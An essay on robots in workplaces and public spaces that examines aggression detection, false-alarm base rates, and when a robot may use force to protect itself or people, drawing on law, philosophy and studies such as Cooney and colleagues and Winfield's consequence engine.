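To respond in time, a robot needs software that detects aggression. Cameras can track a person's joints, so the software can calculate how fast a fist is moving or how quickly the gap between two people is closing. Microphones pick up the loudness, pitch and pace of a voice. Speech recognition turns the words into text, which a language model can check for threats. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, then combines these measurements into a score, and the robot responds when the score crosses a threshold.

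All of these signals can have innocent causes. Two friends sparring in a car park move much like two people fighting. Warehouse workers shout because the conveyor is loud, and the same noise can garble a harmless sentence so that it reads like a threat. Someone with a tic disorder may jerk an arm or swear involuntarily, and a visitor who has just had terrible news may scream. Combining the signals is of limited help, because a play fight can involve fast punches, loud voices and joking threats all at once.

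Even trained people can't infer aggression from agitation alone. Richmond and colleagues describe agitated patients who tap their feet, wring their hands and repeat the same phrase, but say that researchers haven't clearly established how agitation relates to aggression. They also list delirium, psychosis, intoxication and intellectual disability as reasons a patient may be unable to do what staff expect. A robot that mistakes confusion for hostility might repeat an instruction the person can't follow.

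The right response also depends on the kind of aggression. According to the same guidance, a frightened person needs plenty of space and no show of force, while someone who enjoys causing fear should get an unemotional reply and no audience. Robots are good at unemotional replies, but they tend to attract an audience. A robot that can't tell which kind of person it is facing can back off, which is a reasonable response to both.

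### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a robot has 100,000 encounters with people, and 10 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters.

- Real attacks detected: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, although the detector classifies about 99% of encounters correctly. At 500 encounters a day, the robot would raise about five false alarms daily and face a real attack every 20 days. Guards who respond to that many false alarms will soon start ignoring them.

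The result depends mainly on how rare attacks are. If 1% of encounters were attacks, which might happen on a very troubled ward, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real. With only 10 attacks in 100,000 encounters, the false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real. A colleague who glances at a live picture is a better check than a second detector, which would probably make many of the same mistakes, since both would register a play fight as a fight.

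In the example, every real alarm comes with about 105 false ones. If the robot acts on an alarm without other evidence, its response is therefore worthwhile only if it does at least 105 times as much good in a real attack as it does harm in a false alarm. Backing away two metres and falling silent should be worthwhile, because a false alarm then wastes only a few seconds. Messaging a nearby colleague may be too, if checking takes only a glance. Calling the police on an employee who was joking, or locking a door in front of a panicking visitor, would almost certainly do too much harm, and the robot can't undo it.

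Backing away first does little harm if the alarm is false, and it can also help the robot judge whether the threat is real. Most people who set off the detector by accident will carry on with what they were doing when the robot backs away. Someone who follows it and keeps shouting is much more likely to be a real threat, which would justify calling a person over. The robot should go further only if that person confirms the danger or the evidence becomes much stronger, for example if someone starts hitting a colleague.

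False alarms will also affect some employees more than others. An employee with a tic disorder could trigger the detector every shift, while most colleagues never do. If the employer stores every alarm under the name of the person who triggered it, that employee's record will soon look more threatening than anyone else's. Employers should delete unconfirmed alarms and should never discipline anyone because of an alarm alone.

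## May a robot use force to protect itself?

A robot should almost never push, grip or hit a person to protect itself, even when backing away and calling for help have failed and force is the only way left to save itself. A broken wrist harms a person far more than a broken robot harms a company, and the best arguments for letting robots fight back are about protecting people rather than robots.

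### The case against

People may injure an attacker because they have a claim not to be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two main justifications for defensive force. In the first, the attacker is liable, meaning he has no right against the force, usually because he is threatening somebody's rights. In the second, the person who gets hurt keeps that right, but the force prevents something much worse. Some philosophers add that people may give their own lives extra weight simply because those lives are theirs.

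None of this applies well to a robot. Eggert points out in *Autonomised harming* that artificial agents lack the rights and duties that people normally use to judge whether harm is permissible. As far as anyone knows, a robot also has no life of its own to favour.

But the robot's owner does have rights, so someone who smashes a delivery robot wrongs the company that owns it and may be liable to some force for that reason. When a robot protects itself, it is therefore best understood as defending its owner's property.

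American law allows people to use nondeadly force if they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent someone from unlawfully taking their property, according to the summary in *§ 20.02 Defense of Property*. A shop assistant could probably pull a small robot out of a thief's hands. But the force has to stay mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who is about to be slapped for spilling tomato juice and has to accept the slap because she could prevent it only with a flamethrower. If so, an owner surely has to accept a dented robot rather than break someone's wrist to protect it.

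It also matters that a machine would be deciding whether to use force. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, revisits Katko v. Briney, a 1971 case about a shotgun rigged to fire at intruders in a boarded-up Iowa farmhouse. The court held that the owners could not use deadly force to protect an empty building, although the husband could have defended himself with the gun if he had been at home. A robot in the farmhouse would not have changed this, because the robot would also have been property. Iowa Code's *Defense of property* (2015) permits reasonable force against criminal interference with property but does not authorise unattended spring guns or traps.

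The comparison with spring guns is limited because a spring gun can kill, while a robot's shove usually doesn't, and a robot with cameras has a better chance of telling a burglar from a lost child. The comparison fits best when a security robot patrols an empty warehouse with permission to strike. If that robot injures someone, the victim can't sue it. Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* explains that robots are property, so the claim goes to the owner, who would have to explain why the robot hurt a person to prevent damage to itself.

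Defensive force must also be necessary. A robot can often leave, and if it can't, it can accept the damage and be repaired. Its maker can't get around this requirement by designing a robot that is unable to retreat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who destroys his own Taser during an attack, so that he can save himself only by shooting. He probably fails the necessity condition, and a company that saved money by building a robot without a reverse gear probably would too.

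A robot can still resist in some ways, such as locking its wheels while someone tries to drag it off or keeping a cargo door shut. Neither pushes anyone, although the robot should let go if it has trapped somebody's fingers. Asimov's fictional Third Law ranked a robot's survival below human safety, and an amended rule in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) bars self-defence that poses "any risk of harm to a human". Taken literally, the amended rule would forbid even locking the wheels, since someone could strain their back pulling the robot.

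### When a broken robot is dangerous

Damage to a robot can also endanger people. A punctured battery can catch fire, a humanoid can fall on someone, and a cart carrying chemicals can spill them. An attacker who breaks the robot's sensors may leave it moving among bystanders it cannot detect.

This is a good reason to protect robots from damage, but not a strong reason to let them fight. The robot can usually reduce the danger by stopping, lowering itself to the floor and warning people to keep away. A struggle is likely to increase the danger, because a robot with a damaged joint or camera can't control its force well, and the attacker would be the person closest to a damaged battery.

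There could be exceptions. Suppose someone tries to tip a robot loaded with acid down a crowded stairwell, and locking its wheels doesn't help. The robot might then be justified in pushing that person, but only to protect the people on the stairs, which makes it defence of others. The push would be just as justified if the acid were in an ordinary trolley and the robot were standing beside it.

### Robots whose work saves lives

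In *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, Retter (2024) argues for arming robots that carry wounded soldiers to safety, with lethal force as a last resort. Retter concedes that a robot has no interest in its own survival and bases the argument on the Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers, which protects medics even when they aren't treating anyone and medical vehicles even when they are empty. Retter takes this to mean that they are protected for the sake of the care they will provide later. Medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients, so Retter argues that a rescue robot should be able to defend itself for the sake of the soldiers it has yet to reach.

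The argument is weakest where it moves from protection to the use of force. Forbidding soldiers to fire on an empty ambulance is very different from letting the ambulance fire back, and Retter acknowledges that the relevant article doesn't expressly permit arming medical vehicles. Medics may shoot back partly because nobody can ask them to sacrifice themselves, and that reason doesn't apply to a robot.

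Retter's safeguards weaken the case further, since a robot that can follow them will seldom need to shoot anyone to save itself. Because a robot can survive more gunfire than a person, Retter suggests that it could wait until someone fires, put its body between the attacker and the patient, and try talking and nonlethal means first.

The argument is stronger when an attack would interrupt a particular rescue. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her. The attack would only break Valerie's finger, but it would also stop her from reaching Billy. Valerie may plausibly use more force than she could to protect her finger alone, although it is hard to say how much more. Similarly, a visitor might grab a hospital robot that is taking blood to an operating theatre. The robot has no equivalent of Valerie's finger to protect,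 but the patient still needs the blood, so any force would again be defence of others.

The visitor may not know what the robot is carrying, though. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a man makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has rigged his phone to set off a bomb. On one prominent view, he is not liable to be killed, because he has no reason to suspect any danger. A visitor who thinks the robot is delivering laundry is in much the same position. The robot should therefore announce that it is carrying blood for an operation, which may well make the visitor let go.

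Benefits in the more distant future justify much less force. Suppose a robot's work saves one life a year on average. If an attack disables it for a week and nothing replaces it, the expected loss is 7/365, or about 0.02 lives, which might justify a firm push. If a spare takes over within an hour, the expected loss falls to 1/8,760, or about 0.0001 lives, which justifies hardly any force. A hospital that depends on such a robot should buy a spare before it considers letting the robot push people. Most robots at work carry linen, lunches or parts, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

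### Robots with interests of their own

A future robot might matter morally in its own right. Many philosophers think this would require sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues instead that an AI system without any experiences could in principle be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense, which requires the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites related positions, including Sebo and Long's argument that certain AI systems should receive moral consideration by 2030 and Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems economic rights like those of corporations.

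Deserving moral consideration doesn't entitle a robot to injure people. Laws protect animals from suffering without treating them as persons, and a corporation can own property and sue but has no body to defend. A robot could likewise have a claim to decent treatment, which people would enforce on its behalf.

Even if a robot were a person, its case for using force would depend on what it stood to lose. If the AI system runs on a distant server and the attacker breaks only the body it controls, the loss may be more like losing a car than a life. If the system runs inside the robot but was backed up last night, it may lose a day's memories. Some philosophers would say that a restored copy is a different individual, so a backup would help less. Only a robot person that faced something like death would have a claim to self-defense comparable to a human's, and it would still have to leave if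 it could.

This reply therefore goes further than the other two in principle, but it doesn't help any robot that employers can buy now, because nobody has shown that those robots have such interests. Their own statements would be poor evidence, since a company could train a robot to demand rights.

### What people think of a robot that fights back

People seem to hold robots to a stricter standard than humans. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, tested this with a parody video in which people torment a robot resembling Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas until it fights back. Corridor Digital, the studio that made the video, had filmed an actor and mapped a digital robot onto the actor's movements, so the researchers could show the same scenes with either a human or a robot as the victim.

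Each participant saw only one version. They watched 14 clips of abuse, from insults to kicks to gunfire, in random order, then two clips in which the victim fought back. After each clip they rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale: forbidden, unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for, required. They also rated how violent and how abusive it was, and how far it was meant to harm.

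Abuse of the human scored 2.40 on average and abuse of the robot 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference is not statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that people minded both equally. The published averages and spreads are compatible with a small gap in either direction, from 0.1 points more tolerance for abusing the human to 0.4 points more for abusing the robot.

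The difference was clearer for fighting back. Viewers rated it 3.74, close to "discretionary", when the victim was human and 2.99, or "frowned upon", when the victim was a robot (p = 0.003). But the type of victim explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings, so people who watched the same version disagreed a great deal.

Bartneck and Keijsers then used a mediation analysis to test whether how abusive the fighting back looked could account for the gap in acceptability between human and robot. Participants rated the robot's response 1.08 points more abusive than the human's, although the movements were identical, and each extra point of abusiveness went with a drop of 0.51 points in acceptability. Multiplying the two gives 0.55 points, about three quarters of the gap. The rest could easily be chance, so they conclude that perceived abusiveness explains the whole difference.

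The analysis can't show which judgement came first, because people gave both ratings after the same clip. They may have called the robot's blows abusive because they already thought them wrong. The analysis also doesn't explain why the same blow looks more abusive when it comes from a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people want robots protected from harm but don't grant them a right of self-defence, which resembles a common view of animals. They also suggest that people may expect robots to be less emotional than humans, or may find a rebellious robot threatening because of how films portray robots. Viewers may also have assumed that a metal arm hits harder.

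The exclusions call for some caution, because removing people unevenly can make two randomly assigned groups differ. The researchers recruited 166 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and removed 39 who found the clips unrealistic, had seen the video before, or both. That left 127, of whom 59 had seen the human and 68 the robot. Of the 34 who found the clips unrealistic, 23 had watched the real human and only 11 the digital robot, perhaps because the actor moved stiffly to imitate a machine. The significant results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with everyone included. In that analysis, the small difference in ratings of abuse came closer to significance (p = 0.076), with abuse of the robot rated slightly more acceptable.

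An opinion study can't establish whether a robot may fight back, since most people could be wrong about it. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether the robot could feel pain, and knowing this might have changed their answers. Nor does the study separate self-protection from retaliation, because the ratings average two clips of fighting back. In the first, the victim stops an attack by yanking a hockey stick out of a tormentor's hands. In the second, which comes later in the video, the victim hits and kicks people, which may just be revenge.

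Philosophers test their theories against judgements about cases, so the ratings have some bearing on ethics, but reasons would count for more. The study is more useful for predicting how people will react. If a shop's robot hits a customer who has been kicking it, witnesses will probably judge the robot more harshly than a guard who did the same.

### When may a person damage a robot?

The law gives a person considerable freedom to use force against a robot. *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) includes the question of how hard you may shove an office robot that rolls over your foot. Their general answer, set out in *Self-defense against overflying drones* on The Volokh Conspiracy, is that someone who reasonably fears harm from a robot may use proportionate force, as against any other threat. But because the robot is property, force that would be excessive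 against a human will often be reasonable. An employee could therefore probably topple the robot to free their foot, even if the fall wrecked the robot.

When a robot threatens only property, the test is closer to a comparison of costs. A receptionist may not destroy an expensive robot to save a cheap vase. People have to guess the robot's value quickly, so a fancier-looking machine gets more protection, as Froomkin notes in *Robot Law* (2016). This gives manufacturers a perverse reason to make robots look expensive.

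Froomkin and Colangelo would also give people broad freedom to act against robots that seem to be spying on them, because a drone can leave with its recordings before anyone reaches a court. The legal scholar Ryan Calo is more cautious. He says in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that someone who destroys a drone would probably need to have faced a threat to a person or perhaps to property. Calo's view is the better guide at work, because an employee who objects to a robot's cameras knows who runs it and can complain.

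Froomkin and Colangelo propose preventing mistaken attacks by banning armed robots and requiring markings that show what a robot can do. They accept that the law may have to stop treating robots as property if robots become conscious, or perhaps if they can simulate consciousness convincingly. The second condition seems too easy to meet, because a company could then protect its equipment by making it imitate distress convincingly.

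*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) applies American self-defence law to robots on pavements and in other public places. A person claiming self-defence must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and respond proportionally. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable, and courts can consider the person's experiences, such as past abuse. Most American states don't require the person to retreat first.

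In Zhu and colleagues' main example, a tired person is walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly at a constant distance so as not to crowd the person, who becomes afraid of whatever is behind them. When the robot has enough room to overtake, it speeds up. They argue that the person could be justified in striking the robot, even if the blow destroys it.

The robot's log, by contrast, would show that it kept its distance, began to overtake on a clear pavement, and was kicked for no apparent reason. A kick that looks like provocation can be self-defence. This is one of the best reasons not to let robots protect themselves by force, because a robot that struck back here would injure a frightened person who had done nothing wrong.

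The other two examples are less convincing. In one, a robot at a bus stop tries to make itself visible by repeatedly moving into the line of sight of a person trying to read bus numbers. In the other, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down to appear harmless. Both could be unnerving, but a sitting robot hardly suggests imminent harm, and someone who smashed it would have difficulty arguing that the response was reasonable.

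The sitting robot does illustrate that robots have no widely understood way to show they are backing down. People can show it by stepping back. In Rowe v. United States, the court found that a man who had kicked another man regained his right to defend himself when he stepped back. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for robot behaviours that people interpret consistently, studying how attitudes differ between groups, and writing standards for encounters with untrained bystanders.

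They leave out industrial robots because people who work near those usually know how they operate. An employee who knows the night cleaning robot's route has less reason to fear it than a pedestrian does, but a temporary worker on a first night shift may not know that it exists. A robot that comes up behind someone should make a noise early and wait for them to turn round before overtaking.

A person who taunts a robot until it lunges, hoping for an excuse to smash it, has a weaker claim to self-defense. The philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that someone who insults a rival in order to get attacked may not defend himself against the punch he predicted. That rule seems too strict when the attacker is a machine, because stopping it injures nobody. The taunter may still stop the robot, but he should pay for the damage.

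Zhu and colleagues also want companies to state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's. Employers should put this in writing for their staff and promise that nobody will have to pay for a robot they broke to free themselves or a colleague. Otherwise, a new employee whose sleeve is caught in a gripper may hesitate to break the robot because of its price. When a log records that someone attacked a robot, the employer should check what the robot was doing in the minute before and ask the person what they thought was about to happen.

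## May a robot use force to protect a person?

A robot may use force to protect someone from an attacker if nothing gentler would stop the attack and the force is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. Few if any robots now at work could meet those conditions, mainly because their software can't reliably tell who is attacking whom. But the argument for letting a robot use force to protect a person is much stronger than the argument for letting it use force to protect itself, because a person may die if the robot does nothing.

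### The case for stepping in

Cooney and colleagues begin with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. By their account, the attack lasted over half an hour in a crowded residential area, and neither the neighbours nor the police stopped it. They ask whether a nearby robot could help in such a case. They mean ordinary machines, such as cleaning robots and driverless cars, which might defend someone once or twice while in service. These machines may be around late at night, when few people are. A robot can also take the risk of being stabbed, which nobody should ask of a human rescuer.

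They conclude that force could be permissible if the robot's situation meets certain requirements:

- The threat is under way or imminent.
- Nothing short of force would deal with it.
- Intervening is likely to do less harm than not intervening.
- The robot's perception is good enough to understand what is happening and assess the risk, and its physical abilities are good enough to stop the attack.

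The requirement for good perception resembles the rule that a human defender must reasonably believe there is a threat. Cooney and colleagues don't say how confident a robot must be before it uses force, and in practice that threshold would largely determine how often robots hit people.

Comparing harms also goes wrong if everybody's injuries count equally. Suppose three men are beating one woman, and the robot could stop them only by hurting each of them nearly as badly as they would hurt her. If the robot simply added up the injuries, it would stand by. Yet Cooney and colleagues themselves think helping the victim is more desirable when there are more attackers. The comparison works better if injuries to the attackers count for less, because they are liable, while injuries to the victim and bystanders count in full.

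### Why this isn't the trolley problem

People often discuss robot ethics through the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one other person. In the version Cooney and colleagues use, the five are standing where they shouldn't be and the one is where he should be. The researchers see several differences between this situation and an attack.

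In an attack, it is clear who is in the wrong, but the consequences of intervening are uncertain, unlike in the trolley problem, where everyone knows the trolley will kill. A robot might be too weak to stop the attacker, or its hard body might injure him more than he would have injured his victim.

An attack also differs from the trolley problem because doing nothing abandons the person who followed the rules instead of sparing that person.

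Fights are common, although robots able to stop them are not. Cooney and colleagues cite research in which about 80% of children aged 7 to 15 had witnessed a fight. Drivers, by contrast, almost never have to choose between groups of victims, even though vehicles are common. The frequency of fights is a good reason to study the problem, but it is irrelevant to whether the force is right.

The attacker's responsibility matters most. Unlike the one person on the trolley track, an attacker has done something to lose his protection against harm. This difference disappears if the robot targets the wrong person, so the case for force depends on accurate perception far more than any trolley case does.

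### What people in Japan and the United States accept

Cooney and colleagues also ran an online survey. After removing invalid answers, they had 299 respondents in Japan and 249 in the United States. Each respondent watched eight animated videos in random order. Each video lasted eight seconds and showed a defender stopping an attack. Respondents then rated their agreement that the defender's actions were acceptable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

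| Defender | Attacker | Attack | Defence | Country with higher acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Non-lethal | Pushing | United States |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Non-lethal | Pushing | United States |
| Driverless vehicle | Human | Non-lethal | Pushing | United States |
| Human | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Pushing | No significant difference |
| Humanoid robot | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Pushing | No significant difference |
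| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Lethal force | United States |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Pushing | Japan |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Disarming | Japan |

People were most willing to accept a robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker, and least willing to accept the vehicle and the robot that used lethal force. Only the vehicle in Japan scored below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people in neither country rejected even a humanoid that used lethal force against a lethal attacker.

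Japanese respondents preferred a human defender to a humanoid one, while Americans showed no significant preference. The two countries' responses, averaged over all eight videos, didn't differ significantly (p = 0.056).

The comparison between countries is shaky because the samples differed in other ways. The Japanese respondents came from a recruiting agency and the Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk. About half of those recruited in Japan were women, compared with less than a third in the United States. The check for invalid answers also removed 19% of the Americans but under 2% of the Japanese. If some careless respondents passed the check, their answers would have made the differences between videos look smaller, which may be why the Americans seemed to distinguish less between kinds of defender.

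An eight-second animation also leaves out most of what makes the decision hard. Viewers know who the attacker is and never have to consider whether the robot has misunderstood the situation. Cooney and colleagues list a robot's failed attempts to help as a subject for later research. The vehicle appears only against a non-lethal attack, so nobody knows whether people would accept a car that blocked a gunman. A car that pushes a person may also look too much like a car that runs someone over. The survey shows that many people accept the idea when everything goes right, but not whether warehouse staff would accept a robot with permission to push them.

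### What could go wrong

A robot that arrives late to a fight may mistake the victim for the attacker if the victim has taken the attacker's knife. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, examined whether engineers could design police robots that follow the legal rules on violent force. As Cooney and colleagues summarize his examples, an attacker can disguise a weapon or use an ordinary stick or rock, and people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill need special consideration. A deaf worker, for instance, won't respond to a spoken warning.

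In a set of slides, Asaro (2017) notes that identifying a threat takes both a physical model and a psychological model of intent. With the physical model, a robot might work out that a box cutter could reach someone's neck, but it would need the model of intent to tell a threat from two colleagues opening a parcel. Asaro concludes that robots should not use force autonomously, and he asks researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing robots that use violent and lethal force against people. The argument is very strong against weapons but weaker against a robot that just blocks an aisle, because misreading someone's intent then does much less harm.

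The robot's body could also injure people. Cooney and colleagues mention its hard materials, sharp edges and batteries that could explode. They are most interested in cases where attacker and victim are pressed together, where a push is most likely to hurt both. Safety standards limit how hard a robot may touch a person, and a push within those limits may be too weak to stop an attack.

People could also manipulate the robot by faking an attack to make it use force, or by pretending to give up and then attacking again. An employee who knows what triggers the robot could goad a rival into raising a fist near it. Someone could also hack the software and take control of the robot. The law professor Elizabeth Joh points out, in a piece excerpted by Stanford CIS, that guns don't carry this risk, although they may misfire.

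Oversight is another problem with private force. Police use of force is at least subject to public rules and courts that apply them, though these sometimes work badly. But an employer would choose the robot's threshold for force, own the recordings and investigate its own machine. Joh told HuffPost, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions*, that the law on police use of force assumes human decisions about immediate human threats. An autonomous private robot fits that assumption even less well.

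According to Cooney and colleagues, though, Joh doesn't think every security robot is a modern spring gun, because robots will have some ability to distinguish deadly threats from innocent mistakes and petty crime. But that limited ability is not much to rely on when the robot may break somebody's leg.

Robot defenders might even increase violence if people who expect protection are slower to leave. Cooney and colleagues raise this worry because violent crime rose after American states expanded the right to stand one's ground. They doubt that unarmed robots would have the same effect. That seems right, since many of the people those laws encouraged to fight had guns.

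### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, police in Dallas attached about a pound of C4 explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a man who had killed five officers. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot to kill. A post published by the Future of Life Institute (2016) argues that the killing met the legal standard for deadly force, which requires officers to reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

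One reason for doubt, given in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, is that an operator who isn't at the scene is under no pressure to shoot first, and a robot that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas instead. The same reasoning applies at work. A robot can absorb blows while people look for another solution, so it should be harder to show that force was necessary when a robot used it than when a guard did.

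San Francisco's supervisors approved a plan that would have let police use robots for lethal force. After public opposition, they unanimously reversed themselves on 6 December 2022 and sent the measure back to a committee, FindLaw reports. An article from Common Dreams (2022) recommends a law against any force by police robots, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing", and the Policing Project would also forbid police to use robots to physically threaten anyone.

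A ban on robots nudging people is sensible for the police, who can send an officer instead. It would be too strict as a permanent moral rule, because it would forbid a robot to nudge an attacker's arm away from someone's throat. For the next few years, it has the advantage that everyone can understand it.

### Who answers for the harm?

If a security officer pushes someone with a remote-controlled robot, the robot is just a tool, and the officer needs the same justification as for a push by hand. The ACLU makes the same point about police, saying it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer uses a remote-controlled robot or a handheld gun as a weapon. The security officer's employer will usually be liable too if the push was part of the job.

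Responsibility for autonomous force is harder to assign. In the panel discussion *Accountability for the Actions of Robots* (Calo, Chizeck and colleagues), Chizeck notes that established law covers injuries from factory robots, which run their original programming with little human control. Those cases typically involve accidents, whereas a robot that pushes an attacker does so by design. *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*, a student blog post from Suffolk University, asks who is at fault when a security robot uses unnecessary force without malfunctioning.

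The most reasonable party to hold responsible is whoever chose the rule that made the robot push. If the manufacturer built the rule in, the victim should be able to claim against it. If the employer switched the rule on or lowered its threshold, the employer should pay. Often both would share the blame. Criminal charges would be harder to bring because they usually require a person who meant to cause harm or knowingly took a serious risk, such as a manager who ignored reports that the robot had pushed the wrong people.

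It is also unclear whether the company could plead defence of others. Under American law, the defence depends on what the defender reasonably believed. Japan's criminal code, as Cooney and colleagues describe it, allows appropriate force to protect oneself or others when criminal aggression is impending and otherwise unavoidable. Both laws suit a person who judges a situation on the spot. A company that wrote its rule months earlier would have to argue that the rule was reasonable for situations it had never seen.

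A robot that does nothing can create liability too. Cooney and colleagues imagine a victim suing a manufacturer because its robot vacuum cleaner kept cleaning and drowned out the calls for help. The claim would be stronger if the company had advertised protection. They also describe a woman who pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope security robot in 2019 to report a fight, but the button was not connected to the police department. An employer should therefore tell staff what its robots will do in an attack, especially if they will do almost nothing.

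### A robot that accepts a gentle collision

To compare the harm of acting with the harm of standing by, software has to predict both. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small robot that does this for one simple danger, a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A program that they call a consequence engine simulates the robot's possible movements and scores the danger to everyone nearby. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. Their example has four possible movements:

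| Robot's movement | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every movement is equally safe for the person, the program picks one that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the movement least dangerous to the person, so here the robot drives ahead and right. Winfield told the New Statesman that the robot accepts "a gentle collision" rather than let the person fall.

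The working version ran on a laptop that controlled the robot over Wi-Fi. Every half second, the laptop could simulate about 30 movements, each ten seconds into the future. The hole was a marked area of floor, and another small robot stood in for the person. This second robot drove straight ahead, avoided obstacles and couldn't detect the hole. The rescuing robot kept it out of the hole in every run by coming so close that it swerved. The experiment therefore didn't test collisions with people.

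The researchers then sent two such robots towards the hole at once. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that in 33 runs the rescuer saved both robots three times, one robot 16 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save one. The program had no rule for choosing between them. It sometimes sent the rescuer towards one robot, then switched to the other, and the rescuer reached neither in time. Engineers could probably reduce these failures by making the program keep its target unless another becomes clearly more urgent.

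Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used a grid of 25 squares to rebuild the problem of keeping people from falling into a hole. They applied model checking, a method that examines every possible run of a program, and proved that a person never fell in if the robot detected the danger and had a safe path to them. They couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Such a proof can confirm that a robot follows its rule, but not that the danger was real.

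Stopping an attack also differs from stopping a fall into a hole because the robot would hurt one person to save another. Dennis and colleagues' program adds up the danger to all the humans, so it would choose a push that scores 4 for the attacker over a stabbing that scores 10 for the victim. But if it had to push three attackers, the total would be 12, and it would wrongly stand by because it counts everyone's injuries equally.

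Winfield says in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* that engineers can practically build a robot that weighs consequences, because a simulation can estimate them, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties. Engineers would have to add fault separately, because it is not a consequence. They would also have to add probabilities, because a man who points a knife may be bluffing, whereas the robot in the experiment always drove straight ahead.

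### A knife in the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse worker who has been cutting open boxes points the knife at a colleague and threatens to stab him. They stand three metres apart in an aisle between two racks. A 150-kilogram mobile robot is four metres from the gap between them, and nobody else is in sight. The knife alone is weak evidence of a threat, because warehouse staff use knives all day, but the words and the pointing make a real threat much more likely.

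The robot should stop its delivery and silently message security. This requires no force and does little harm even if the alarm is false, as most would be.

The siren should stay off while the two men are only talking. If the man with the knife lunges or traps his colleague against the rack, sounding the siren meets both conditions. It may bring someone from the next aisle within seconds, and a few moments of painful noise are clearly proportionate to preventing a stabbing.

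Earlier in the confrontation, the robot could flash red light towards the ends of the aisle to keep others from walking in. Cooney and colleagues cite research suggesting that a robot can use blinking red light to warn people to stay away. Dazzling the attacker, however, is a use of force. It might be proportionate to a knife attack, but in a narrow aisle it would probably also dazzle the colleague, who needs to see the blade and the way out. The attacker would also be no less dangerous when half-blinded. The robot should therefore use light only as a warning.

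Obstruction means driving into the gap between the men and stopping without touching anyone. A low robot won't stop an arm from reaching over it, but it can keep the men about a metre apart. Timing is the main difficulty. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs almost three seconds to cover four metres, while a man can cross three metres in little more than one second. The robot therefore has to start moving before the lunge, when it isn't yet certain that it needs to intervene.

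If the colleague can walk away, the robot should stay where it is, because rolling towards a frightened or angry man could provoke him. If the colleague can't get away, the robot is justified in moving slowly between the two men, as long as it leaves both of them a way out. The likely harm is a bruise if someone walks into the robot, which is minor compared with a stab wound.

Pushing is necessary only if the man is stabbing his colleague or about to, the colleague can't escape, and neither the alarm nor the obstruction has worked. Even then, the robot should use the mildest push that might work. Pushing him slowly towards the open end of the aisle would be proportionate even if he fell and broke a wrist. Crushing him against the rack could kill him, and would be unnecessary if a slower push could separate the two men.

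The harder problem is whether the robot has the right man. Suppose a serious stabbing counts as 100 units of harm and the push itself as 5. Pushing the attacker lowers the chance of a stabbing by 30 percentage points, which saves 30 units. Pushing the victim by mistake raises the chance by the same amount. If *p* is the probability that the robot has picked the right man, the expected benefit is:

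30*p* − 30(1 − *p*) − 5 = 60*p* − 35

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 58%. The numbers are invented, but they show why comparing expected harm isn't enough. It would let a robot push people when there was a 40% chance that it was pushing an innocent man into a knife. The calculation leaves out a person's claim against being treated this way, so the robot would need to be far more certain than that. Today's software probably couldn't be that certain in a struggle where the knife may change hands.

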